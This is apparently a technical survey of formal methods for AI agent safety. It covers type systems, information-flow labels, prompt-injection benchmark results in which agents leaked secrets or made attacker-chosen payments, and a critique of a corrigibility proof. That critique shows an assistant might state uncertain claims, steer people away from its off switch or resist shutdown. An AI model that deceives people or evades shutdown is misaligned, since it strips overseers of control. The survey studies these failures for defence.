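Moon and Varshney argue that a more capable AI cannot weaken the guarantee. This is true of the theorem, which does not depend on the AI's capability, but in practice a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the interface if one exists. They also treat the attacks covered by testing as a subset of those covered by verification, which is true only of attacks that go through the interface. A tester who attacks the deployed system might find a flaw in the parser or the kernel, neither of which is in the formal model.

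The second premise is that the property can be stated in terms of actions, events and the state of the model. Even simple rules can be hard to state correctly. In the Dafny theorem, the file rule requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If the folder is /work, the path /work/../secrets satisfies the rule, but an operating system normally interprets ".." as "go up one folder" and opens /secrets. Unless other code resolves the path first, the proved rule allows a read outside the workspace.

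A more careful rule can fix the file example, but no rule at this boundary can express truthfulness. Suppose an agent may email customers. A verifier can check that the recipient is on the approved list, because that is a condition on the action's arguments, but whether the message is true depends on what the words mean and on facts that the model does not contain. A designer could replace part of the message with a numerical field for the amount spent and require it to equal the guard's total. That would guarantee the number but leave the rest of the message unchecked. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from the guarantee.

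Harm that comes from a combination of actions falls between these cases. A policy may allow an agent to read a confidential file and to email a customer, but doing one after the other could leak the file. The policy can forbid the combination only if the state records what the agent has read. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans, rather than single actions, among the field's most important open problems. Of the three rules for PocketFlow, only the step limit depends on what the agent did earlier.

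## Type properties of programs that call a language model

Moon and Varshney's proof covers one agent framework. A type system lets someone prove a guarantee once for a whole programming language. Every program that passes the type checker then has that guarantee, including programs a language model writes while the agent is running.

### A typing rule

The following program asks a language model how much it wants to spend, then works out how much of a 3-unit budget would remain:

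```
case parse (ask "How many units?") of
  Some d -> 3 - d
  None   -> 3
```

The function `ask` sends text to the model and returns the reply, so its type is String → String. The function `parse` tries to read the reply as an integer and has type String → Option Int. A value of type Option Int is either `Some` followed by an integer or `None`.

A type checker works out the type of the whole program from the types of its parts, using typing rules. This is the rule for calling a function:

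$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash f : A \to B \qquad \Gamma \vdash a : A}{\Gamma \vdash f\,a : B}$$

Γ lists the types of the variables in scope, and "Γ ⊢ a : A" means that a has type A given that list. Once the checker has established both claims above the line, it can derive the one below. So if f turns an A into a B, and a is an A, then applying f to a gives a B.

Using the rule twice shows that the call to `ask` has type String and the call to `parse` has type Option Int. The rule for `case` requires both branches to have the same type. In the first branch, the checker adds d : Int to Γ, so 3 − d has type Int. The second branch also has type Int, so the whole program does too. The checker would reject `3 - ask "How many units?"` because it subtracts a String from an Int.

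### Progress and preservation

If the model replies "2", the program runs like this:

```
case parse (ask "How many units?") of ...
case parse "2" of ...
case Some 2 of ...
3 - 2
1
```

If the model replies "two or three", the third line is `case None of ...` and the result is 3.

A program is stuck if it has not finished but has no next step, as with `3 - "2"`. Two standard theorems together show that well-typed programs never get stuck:

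- **Progress.** A well-typed program with no undefined variables is either a finished value or can take a step.
- **Preservation.** If a program of type τ takes a step, the result also has type τ.

Being well typed is therefore an inductive invariant. The checker establishes it at the start, every step preserves it, and no stuck program satisfies it. A well-typed program thus never gets stuck, although it may run forever.

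Every line of the example has type Int. In the first step, the reply "2" replaces a call of type String. Every reply is a String, so the program would still type-check with any other reply. `Some 2` then replaces a call of type Option Int, and 2 replaces d, which the checker had assumed was an Int.

Progress also requires `parse` to return something for every string and the `case` expression to cover both possible results. Without the `None` branch, the reply "two or three" would leave the program stuck, so the checker must reject a program that omits that branch. The model also has to reply, because the program cannot continue if the connection fails and `ask` never returns. A programmer can allow for this by having `ask` return an `Option String`, with `None` for a timeout.

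### Replacing the model with a function

Zhou and colleagues study agents that act by writing type-checked programs, and prove a theorem that also covers programs that call the model again. They extend an ordinary programming language, L, with an agent call of return type `Option t`, where the surrounding program determines `t`. If the model writes a program of type `t`, the call returns that program wrapped in `Some`. Otherwise, it returns `None`.

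A program's trace is the sequence of tool calls with side effects that it makes. A type property is a claim about the traces of every program of a given type, such as "programs of type Int make no tool calls with side effects". The theorem is that adding agent calls to L preserves every type property of L.

The proof turns any program with agent calls into an ordinary L program that behaves identically:

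1. Treat the language model as a function from prompts to programs. Nobody needs to know which function it is, only that a computer could calculate it.
2. Replace each agent call with an ordinary function that looks up the model's program, type-checks it, and runs it if it passes.
3. Do the same for any agent calls inside the model's program. Each call has a limit on how deeply further calls can nest, and the limit falls by at least 1 at each level. At 0, the call returns `None`, so the replacement comes to an end.
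4. Show by induction on the limit that the new program has the same traces as the original. The new program is a well-typed L program, so the type property holds for it, and therefore for the original.

As with havoc, the argument covers every possible reply, and the type check turns the unsuitable ones into `None`.

The proof is not machine-checked, and it treats the model as deterministic, although a language model may give different outputs for the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the properties they study, and suggest storing and reusing replies where it does. Traces also leave out the request to the model itself, so a program could satisfy a property about tool calls while sending confidential data to the model's provider.

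### Typed calculi for agents

A calculus is a programming language small enough to prove theorems about. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) proves progress and preservation for a calculus with model calls, tools, memory, loops with a maximum number of steps, and guards. A guard checks a result, for instance that a reply has exactly three words, and stops the program if the check fails.

The type-safety theorem guarantees that a well-typed program either produces a value of the right type or ends in a guard failure. A program whose guard rejects every reply therefore counts as type-safe, even though it never produces a value.

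The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, checked 42 theorems about the calculus. They assume that every model call and tool call returns a value of the declared type, and that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Liu acknowledges that real services have timeouts and usage limits.

Some of the theorems are too strong as printed. The progress theorem allows undefined variables, but a lone variable is neither a finished value nor able to take a step. According to the theorem about loops, a loop with limit n runs at most n times, but the proof assumes that each pass restarts the loop at most once, which the typing rule does not require. A well-typed loop that restarts itself twice per pass would still stop, but it would run 7 times with a limit of 3 and more than a million times with a limit of 20. Coq's check applies to the statements in the Coq files, which may differ from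 the printed ones.

Liu's main experiment tested a tool that scans agents' configuration files for missing settings. The tool flagged 786 of 835 files from GitHub. In a manual check of 50 flags, 23 were false alarms because the setting was in Python code or elsewhere outside the file. Scanning the Python code as well removed 22 of these false alarms. The experiment did not test the type-safety theorem.

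Sterling's calculus uses types to keep each agent to its own part of the state. An agent with role r has the type

$$\text{Slice}(r) \times \Omega \rightharpoonup \text{Action}(r).$$

Slice(r) is the part of the state role r needs, Ω is the set of oracle traces, and Action(r) contains the changes role r may propose to the meta-agent. The half-arrow means that an agent may fail to return an action. This would leave the program stuck, so progress requires every agent to return one.

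The paper includes a type-safety theorem, but its other results don't depend on that theorem. No proof assistant checked any of the proofs. Sterling provides working code for two applications, drug-test billing and the disclosure of security flaws, but no measurements of how well agents perform.

### Capability types

Types can also control what a program does with secret data. A capability is a value, such as a file handle, that a program must hold to have some effect on the world. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Scala in which a function's type lists the capabilities it can use. For example, a function that writes text to the file f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. A function of type `String -> String` is pure, meaning it uses no capabilities.

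Their system, TACIT, puts secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can transform the contents with `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

```scala
secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)        // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })    // rejected
```

The result of `map` is also `Classified`. If the agent prints it, the user sees the text but the language model receives only `Classified(****)`. A second, trusted model can summarise secret documents, and its summaries are also `Classified`.

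Earlier work provides machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system. TACIT also needs a "safe mode", which bans features that could bypass the types, such as unchecked type conversions. Odersky and colleagues say it would take a further proof to show that safe mode delivers its guarantees. The compiler and TACIT's own library are also part of the trusted base.

A pure function can still leak information through how long it runs. For example, it could loop for ten seconds if a password starts with "a" and return immediately otherwise. TACIT does not cover leaks through timing or termination. It also cannot control what an external program does after the agent starts it.

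In the main experiment, agents were given a software project containing secrets. Of the 131 trials per model, 120 combined an ordinary task with an injected instruction, and the other 11 used direct requests for secrets or impersonation of someone in authority.

| Model | Trials that leaked secrets, with `Classified` | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

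Sonnet rarely leaked anything even without the wrapper, so the difference for that model is weak evidence. Eight of MiniMax's 11 leaks came from the 11 direct requests.

Writing Scala had little effect on how well agents did ordinary work. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with standard tool calls. On a benchmark of 300 software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it.

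### Noninterference

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose an agent sends the email "rich!" if an account balance is above a threshold. The email contains no account data, but anyone who receives it learns something about the balance. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that changes to secret inputs never affect public outputs.

Information-flow type systems enforce noninterference by adding labels such as "secret" to types and checking a program before it runs. LLMbda, the calculus in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), has no static types. It attaches labels to values at run time instead, partly because an agent's code may not exist until the model writes it. A value can be secret, untrusted, both or neither, and a result takes on the labels of everything that influenced it. The conversation with the language model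 also has a label, which the model's replies inherit.

Labels are easy to get wrong. Suppose a program has a public conversation with a model and sends "Set x = true" only if a secret bit is 1. Even if the program marks the conversation as secret when it sends the message, the model's later answer about x reveals the bit, because the conversation stays public when the bit is 0 and nothing is sent. LLMbda therefore stops any run that tries to change a public conversation because of a secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that an agent reads), lacks such a check.

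The formal property compares two programs, e₀ and e₁, that differ only in data an observer at level m cannot see. Their starting conversations must also look the same to the observer. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probabilities of the results that the observer sees. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The property is

$$e_0 \sim_m e_1 \implies \mu_0 \smile \mu_1.$$

The symbol ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible, that is, taking the larger probability for each result gives a total of at most 1. In the following example, the secret is a single bit.

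| Secret | "yes" | "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The larger probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the property holds. The whole gap between the rows could come from differences in which runs finish. If the second row were 0.4, 0.6 and 0, the total would be 1.1 and the property would fail.

The property allows the secret to affect the output a little. Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the rows is at most the average chance that a run doesn't finish. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each result's probability. In the example, the distance and the average chance are both 0.15. If every run finishes, the rows' probabilities must be identical.

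The proof uses a modified way of running programs that skips any computation the observer cannot see and returns a dummy value in its place. Both programs then give the same probabilities, ω. Skipping a computation can't prevent a run from finishing, so no probability in ω is smaller than the corresponding one in μ₀ or μ₁. Since the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1, μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible.

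Lean checked the proof of this theorem, which covers every LLMbda program, including those that run code the model generates. Lean also checked a proof that the interpreter follows the calculus, assuming that the conversation determines the probability of each reply from the model. The interpreter's oracle takes both the conversation and the call number as input, so the same prompt can get different replies. The proof does not cover the code that sends the request over the network.

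The theorem has several limits:

- **Termination.** A policy violation stops the program, which counts as not finishing. Someone who can see this and rerun the program may be able to extract a secret one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues describe such a leak in CaMeL, whose retry loop sits outside the code that tracks labels.
- **Timing.** The calculus records what a program returns but not how long it takes.
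- **Tools.** All tools and data sources are functions inside the program. For a real bank account, someone has to connect the software correctly and label its data.
- **Endorsement.** A program can deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted. Lean checked that this cannot leak secrets, but it can let an attacker influence trusted actions.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, using three language models. The agent resisted 1,294 of 1,296 attacks. However, in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed actions that the agent's plan would never include, so these cases did little to test the labels. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on and 32 with them off. The LLMbda agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies, so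 the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the calculus.

### Well typed but wrong

If the model in the budget example replies "5", the program returns −2, which is a perfectly good Int. A refinement type can prevent this by adding a condition, such as

$$\{d : \text{Int} \mid 0 \le d \le 3\}.$$

A parser for this type would reject 5, but a refinement works only for conditions that a program can test. "The payment went through" is a String whether or not it is true, and so are dangerous instructions. Limiting the reply to `Approve` or `Reject` rules out malformed answers, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

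A type checker usually accepts the declared type of an external tool without seeing the tool's code. If a tool declared as String → Int returns text, preservation fails at that step. A tool can also return a value of the right type but do the wrong thing, as when a function called `archive` deletes a file. TACIT's library marks such trust explicitly with `@assumeSafe`, which exempts a module from the safe-mode restrictions and leaves the module's programmer responsible for checking it.

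Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent's plan endorsed the data as trusted. Removing endorsement blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment. Without endorsement, the agent completed 30 of 48 runs with Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36, and 26 with MiMo-v2.5, down from 31.

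## Proving that one choice always scores higher than another

Once each choice has a score, a utility comparison can show which of two well-typed answers is better. For choices a and b and a domain D, it has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in D, \quad U(a, x) \ge U(b, x).$$

The strict form replaces ≥ with >. In the spending example, where refusing scores 0 and overspending scores d − 10, refusing always wins when requests go up to 3. A larger domain can change the answer:

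| Largest possible request | Refusing compared with overspending |
|---|---|
| 9 | Always scores higher |
| 10 | Never scores lower, but ties at 10 |
| 11 or more | Sometimes scores lower, because paying 11 scores 1 |

If a request can be any byte value, paying scores higher than refusing for all 245 values from 11 to 255, so an agent that chose by score would overspend. Capping requests at 9 fixes this. So does scoring an overspending payment as −d, since refusing then scores higher for every positive d.

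### Outcomes, averages and policies

The comparison above treats each case separately, so it needs no probabilities. If refusing scores higher for every possible request, it also scores higher on average, however likely each request is.

A comparison of expected values gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an overspending request is for 21 units with probability p and for 1 unit otherwise. Paying scores 11 in the first case and −9 in the second, for an average of 20p − 9. Refusing therefore scores higher on average if p is below 0.45, even though it scores lower whenever the request is for 21 units. Anyone who relies on this result needs evidence about p.

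Comparing whole policies also accounts for a choice's later effects. Suppose that refusing a request for 1 unit makes a supplier cancel a contract, which lowers the next round's score by 12. Refusing then scores 9 higher in the first round but 3 lower overall. Models often multiply a score t rounds ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is below 0.75, the later loss counts for less than 9, so refusing scores higher overall.

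### Weights and strict priorities

Designers often want to rank several goals. A lexicographic order compares options on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. Dennis and Fisher's emergency-landing policy and Drechsler and Plump's ranked rules use priorities of this general kind.

A weighted sum combines the scores for all goals into one number. It keeps a more important goal first only if the smallest possible loss on that goal outweighs the largest possible total gain on the less important ones. For example, if safety is either 0 or 1, with weight w, and usefulness runs from 0 to 100, with weight 1, then any w above 100 makes every safe option score higher than every unsafe one. If usefulness has no upper limit, no finite w can guarantee this.

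### The off-switch game

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses weighted priorities to design an assistant that lets people switch it off. Nayebi aims to meet five criteria for corrigibility that Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky proposed in 2015: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its task.

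The basic game lasts one round. The world is in some state S, and the assistant and a human each observe only part of it. The assistant may send a message, and then it either acts at once (which disables the off switch), switches itself off, or waits for the human. If it waits, the human either replies ON and the action goes ahead, or replies OFF and the assistant shuts down.

The assistant maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅. The last column gives example weights.

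| Utility | What it measures | Values | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | Whether the assistant waits | 1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | 10 |
| U₂, switch access | Change in the expected chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| U₃, truthfulness | Whether every message is true | 1 or −1 | 6 |
| U₄, low impact | Average change in chosen features of the world | −1 to 0 | 5 |
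| U₅, task | Usefulness to the human | −B to B | 1 |

The weights must fall from α₁ to α₅, stay positive and satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

Here |c_min| is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty U₄ can give. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights meet all three conditions, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. If U₄ could give a penalty as small as 0.01, the third condition would require α₄ to be above 200. In a revised version published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to a multiple of a fixed step, which keeps the smallest one from being tiny.

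### Why the assistant waits

Nayebi's proof compares the worst score the assistant can get by waiting with the best it can get otherwise. The proof takes U₂ to be 0 whenever the assistant waits.

$$\text{worst when waiting: } 10 + 0 - 6 - 5 - 1 = -2 \qquad\quad \text{best otherwise: } -10 + 0 + 6 + 0 + 1 = -3$$

Every outcome of waiting therefore scores at least 1 higher than every outcome of the other two moves. Because this compares individual outcomes, it holds whatever the probabilities are and however the human behaves. An SMT solver could check it by searching for utilities within these ranges that make waiting score no higher than one of the other moves, and it would find none.

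The result shows only that the assistant waits. Under the rules of the game, a reply of OFF then shuts it down, but a real system would need a reliable mechanism to do this.

The proof uses similar arguments for truthfulness and low impact. The three guaranteed margins are

$$\begin{aligned} \Delta_1 &= 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 1 && \text{(waiting)} \\ \Delta_2 &= 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 5 && \text{(telling the truth)} \\ \Delta_3 &= |c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 0.5 && \text{(avoiding impact).} \end{aligned}$$

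The three conditions do not enforce a strict order among all five utilities, although Nayebi calls the weighted sum lexicographic. On U₂ and U₃ together, a true message that comes with the greatest possible loss of switch access scores −7 + 6 = −1, while a lie that leaves the switch alone scores 0 − 6 = −6. The true message has the higher total, but a strict order would put the lie first because U₂ ranks above U₃.

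Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria across a certain class of environments, and presents the separate utilities as a way around this. But their weighted sum is also a single number. The impossibility proof relies on an action that replaces all future rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward. If the constant is large enough, an agent that maximises the weighted sum would take that action too. The off-switch game contains no such action, and its task utility has a limit. Nayebi stressed that limit in a January 2026 talk, pointing out that an unlimited task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

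### Premises of the one-round theorem

In the July 2025 version, U₂ was always 0. That version counted the switch as working if waiting and then receiving OFF led to a "shutdown state", but it defined shutdown states to include every state reached in that way. The switch therefore counted as working even if someone had cut its wire. The February 2026 version fixes this by recording in the state whether the agent is on or off.

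With the repaired definition, U₂ = 0 during a wait becomes an assumption that could be false. The action that the human approves might damage the switch, or the human's reply might change the assistant's beliefs about whether the switch works. If U₂ could fall to −1 during a wait, the worst waiting score in the example would be −9, and the proof would require α₁ > 13.

The truthfulness result has a more serious gap. The proof replaces each false message with a true one, but the assistant may not know which of its messages are false. Suppose it is 99% sure that a file has a backup, and the human will approve deleting the file only if the assistant says there is a backup. Deleting the file scores 1 on the task if the backup exists and −1 if it doesn't, and shutting down scores 0. Assume that nothing here affects U₂ or U₄.

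| Message | Deference | Truthfulness | Task | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The file has a backup" | 10 | 6 × 0.98 = 5.88 | 0.98 | 16.86 |
| No message | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 |

According to the theorem, every optimal policy sends only true messages, but the best policy here makes the claim, which is false 1% of the time. With these weights, the assistant would make the claim whenever its chance of being wrong was below 1 in 14. The margin Δ₂ compares individual outcomes, but an assistant that can't see the whole state has to compare expected values. The theorem's conclusion would hold if the assistant were limited to messages whose truth it can determine from its own observations.

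For low impact, the proof also assumes that some true message always achieves U₄ = 0. This holds only if the approved action leaves all the chosen features as they would otherwise have been, and many useful actions would change at least one of them.

A corrigible assistant is not necessarily beneficial. In one of Nayebi's examples, the task always scores −2, shutting down scores −1, and the human always replies ON. The assistant correctly waits for approval, then carries out the task, which is the worse option. To prove that the assistant is beneficial in a single round, Nayebi assumes that the human shuts it down whenever acting has a lower expected score than shutting down, and that shutting down scores at least 0 on average.

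### Errors in the learned utilities

A real assistant would have to learn its utilities from data, so Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when they are slightly wrong. Failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or causing any impact that U₄ penalises. The bound is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\varepsilon = (1 + 0.2 + 2)\,\varepsilon = 3.2\,\varepsilon.$$

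The error ε has two parts. One is how far the assistant's expected score falls short of the best possible, and the other is four times the largest error in the learned score. To keep the bound at 1% with the example weights, ε must be at most about 0.003, on a scale from −29 to 17. The bound also assumes the premises above. In the backup example, the assistant can make a false statement 1% of the time even when ε is 0.

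The learned score must be accurate for every possible history, meaning every combination of state, observations, message and moves. The abstract, even after Nayebi's November 2025 revision, instead describes the error as mean-squared. Suppose the learned score is exact except in one history out of a million equally weighted ones, where it is wrong by 20. The mean-squared error is 0.0004, but the error used in the theorem must be 20, and the bound on the failure probability becomes 256. An assistant that maximises the learned score may also seek out histories whose learned score is too high, so a low average error on test data does not make such histories harmless.

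### Many rounds

The multi-round theorem adds up discounted scores over T rounds. A safe move now could lead to lower scores later, so the theorem requires each margin to exceed the largest possible later loss,

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

This is possible only if γ is below 1/9:

1. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄ and ε₀ is more than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ).
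2. The impact margin Δ₃ is less than α₄, because |c_min| is at most 1.
3. For Δ₃ to exceed ε₀, 8γ/(1 − γ) must therefore be less than 1, which means γ < 1/9.

At that limit, a score two rounds ahead counts for about 1% of a score now. With the example weights, γ would have to be below about 0.0085. Nayebi's appendix increases α₄ until the margin is large enough, which gives a limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1. But the three higher weights must then increase too, which raises B_max. For larger γ, the appendix suggests clipping the rewards. If each round's score is clipped to between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K and the later loss can reach 2Kγ/(1 − γ), so clipping cannot raise the limit above γ = 1/2.

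The failure bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it includes the factor 1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾. With γ = 0.1, this factor is 11,111 for five rounds, and each further round multiplies it by about 10. Another part of the theorem limits a "control meter", which rises from 0 to 1 as people lose control. Even if the assistant never fails, the upper bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.9 is 96% for ten rounds.

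The theorem's condition for benefiting the human over several rounds is effectively impossible to meet. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any history without a failure, and let B be the maximum task utility. The permitted error is proportional to g − B. Since g cannot exceed B, the permitted error is never positive, and it is 0 only when g equals B. The February 2026 version keeps this condition and the one that forces γ below 1/9.

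A commenter on Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* raised a related objection. The commenter argued that an agent that ranks expected values in strict order will in practice consider only its first priority, unless it can predict the relevant effects with certainty. Nayebi replied that the four safety utilities are one-step tests, which the assistant can pass in each round without looking ahead, so discounting does not affect them.

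The reply suggests a better argument than the one in the paper. Suppose the assistant is about to fail for the first time. It could instead wait, tell the truth and avoid impact from then on, which would earn the maximum safety score in every later round. Only the task score could be lower, by at most 2Bα₅ per round. The safe policy therefore wins if

$$|c_{\min}|\,\alpha_4 > \frac{2B\alpha_5}{1-\gamma}.$$

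The weight order ensures that the gains from waiting and truthfulness are larger still. With γ = 0.99 and the other example values, an α₄ above 400 is enough. This still depends on the one-round premises and assumes that the safety scores stay at their maximum after a shutdown. With the original weights, the assistant earns 16 points per round by waiting and telling the truth. If those points stopped at shutdown, it would have a reason to steer the human away from pressing the switch, for example by choosing which truths to mention.

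The criterion about successors holds by stipulation, because the multi-round theorem defines creating a new agent so that the agent inherits the same utilities. Applying the results to language models would also require ways to measure each utility. The first version of the paper suggested using the probability of a stop token to measure deference and tests of factual accuracy to measure truthfulness. The revised version presents the results as a guide to what to estimate, not as a ready-made solution for current models.

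*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that meet all five criteria and a sixth. It also describes a case in which an agent provably meets the original five but is still less corrigible than its designers would ideally like.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean

All of these proofs begin with a utility function that somebody chose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, from 1944, begins with preferences and derives a utility function from them. The preferences are between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The theorem has three kinds of axiom:

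- **Order.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, and if it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then it likes p at least as much as r.
- **Continuity.** If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse than q.
- **Independence.** If p is better than q, it stays better when both are mixed with the same lottery r in the same proportion.

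If the axioms hold, each outcome x has a utility u(x) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, we can assign a utility of 1 to a refund and 0 to getting nothing. If the agent is indifferent between a voucher and a 70% chance of a refund, the voucher's utility is 0.7. A 50% chance of a voucher then scores 0.35, so the agent prefers a 40% chance of a refund, which scores 0.4.

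*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the theorem in Lean for a finite, non-empty set of outcomes, and reports machine-checked proofs that the utility function exists and is unique. However, its continuity axiom is too strong, in both the text and the Lean code, because it applies whenever p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is better than r. This allows p and q to be the same lottery.

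Let p and q both be a certain refund, and let r be a certainty of nothing. The axiom then implies that some gamble between a refund and nothing is better than a certain refund. But since a refund is better than nothing, independence implies that every such gamble is worse than a certain refund.

The same contradiction arises whenever an agent prefers one lottery to another, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the printed axioms. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents that agent's preferences. Lean's kernel could correctly accept a proof from these axioms, because it checks whether the conclusion follows from them, not whether an agent with strict preferences can satisfy them. The classical theorem avoids the problem by applying the axiom only when the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r. This makes the axiom weaker, so any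 proof that relied on the stronger version would need checking again.

### Consistent preferences can still be bad

Li presents the formalisation as a foundation for AI alignment and for systems that provably follow principles of rational choice. But the theorem covers only a single agent's preferences, not what people value. Proving that an agent is aligned would require a further definition and a separate proof.

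If an agent's preferences satisfy the classical axioms, then reversing all of them gives preferences that also satisfy the axioms. If u represents the original preferences, −u represents the reversed ones. An agent that prefers keeping secrets to leaking them can therefore be just as consistent as one that prefers leaking them.

It also matters what counts as an outcome. If outcomes describe only the final state of the world, the utility function cannot distinguish an assistant that waited for permission from one that reached the same state without it. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues for similar reasons that preferences over future states are a poor fit for corrigibility. Nayebi's U₁ avoids the problem by scoring the assistant's move directly. Outcomes can also include the whole history, but with enough detail almost any behaviour can satisfy the axioms, so satisfying them reveals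 less about the agent.

Some designers deliberately reject the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent would not rank running for longer above shutting down sooner, so it would plausibly not use resources to resist shutdown. Because its preferences violate the axiom, the theorem does not supply a utility function for them.

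Designers also disagree about which goal should come first. Nayebi's assistant loses points for switching itself off, whereas *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses giving an AI system the primary goal of being turned off. A large enough weight can make either goal dominate a bounded task reward, so the arithmetic can't be used to choose between them.

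## What no checking procedure can decide

The proof of the spending cap covered only one guard. A company whose AI agents write new programs every day might want a checker that takes any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. No such checker exists, because it would solve the halting problem of determining whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

Suppose a program D can correctly determine, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Then someone could write a program G that takes p and uses D to check whether p halts on its own code. G loops forever if D answers yes and halts if D answers no. When G runs on its own code, it therefore loops forever if D answers that it halts, and halts if D answers that it doesn't. D is wrong in both cases, so D cannot exist.

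Now call a program safe if it never pays out more than 3 units. For any p and x, consider this program:

```
simulate p on x, with payments disabled
pay 4 units
```

Suppose a program's first line runs another program p on input x, and its second line performs a forbidden action. The program reaches the second line only if p halts on x, so it is unsafe if p halts and safe if p runs forever. A checker that correctly classified every program as safe or unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. Kang and Kim state that this reduction requires that simulating p neither trigger the forbidden action nor prevent it afterwards. The reduction also assumes unlimited time and memory.

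### Confirmable and decidable sets

A set of programs is decidable if some procedure always stops and correctly answers whether a program belongs to the set. It is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. If a set and its complement are both confirmable, the set is decidable, because a computer can run the two procedures side by side until one accepts.

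An unsafe program eventually overspends, so a procedure can confirm that it is unsafe by running it long enough. No procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because combining it with the first procedure would decide safety, which is undecidable.

People can still prove that particular programs are safe, because the theorem only rules out a single procedure for all programs, and an inductive proof deals with one program or one family. But for any given proof system, such as Lean's logic, some safe programs have no proof of safety in that system. If every safe program had one, a computer could confirm each of them by listing all possible proofs in turn (assuming the logic proves no false safety claims).

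Designers can avoid such programs by running only those they can prove safe. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later.

### Rulebooks with checkable evidence

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who reads the programs an AI assistant submits and decides which may run. One rulebook covers permitted programs and another covers forbidden ones. Each verdict needs a certificate, finite evidence that a computer can check. For example, the number of steps a program takes to overspend can serve as the certificate that it overspends. Such a rulebook can exactly describe a set of programs if and only if the set is confirmable.

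The results differ between three requirements:

| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover every violation? | Can it cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whether a secret bit is 0 or 1 | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |

The proofs for confidentiality use two programs built around an arbitrary program p. The first simulates p and then publishes the secret, so it complies only if p never halts. The second publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but simulates p before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. If p never halts, the second program outputs 0 for one secret and nothing for the other, which is a violation. A procedure that could confirm every compliant program, or every violating one, could therefore confirm every program that never halts, which no procedure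 can do. The result assumes an observer who cannot measure time or tell a stopped program from a slow one, and a different observer could change the classification.

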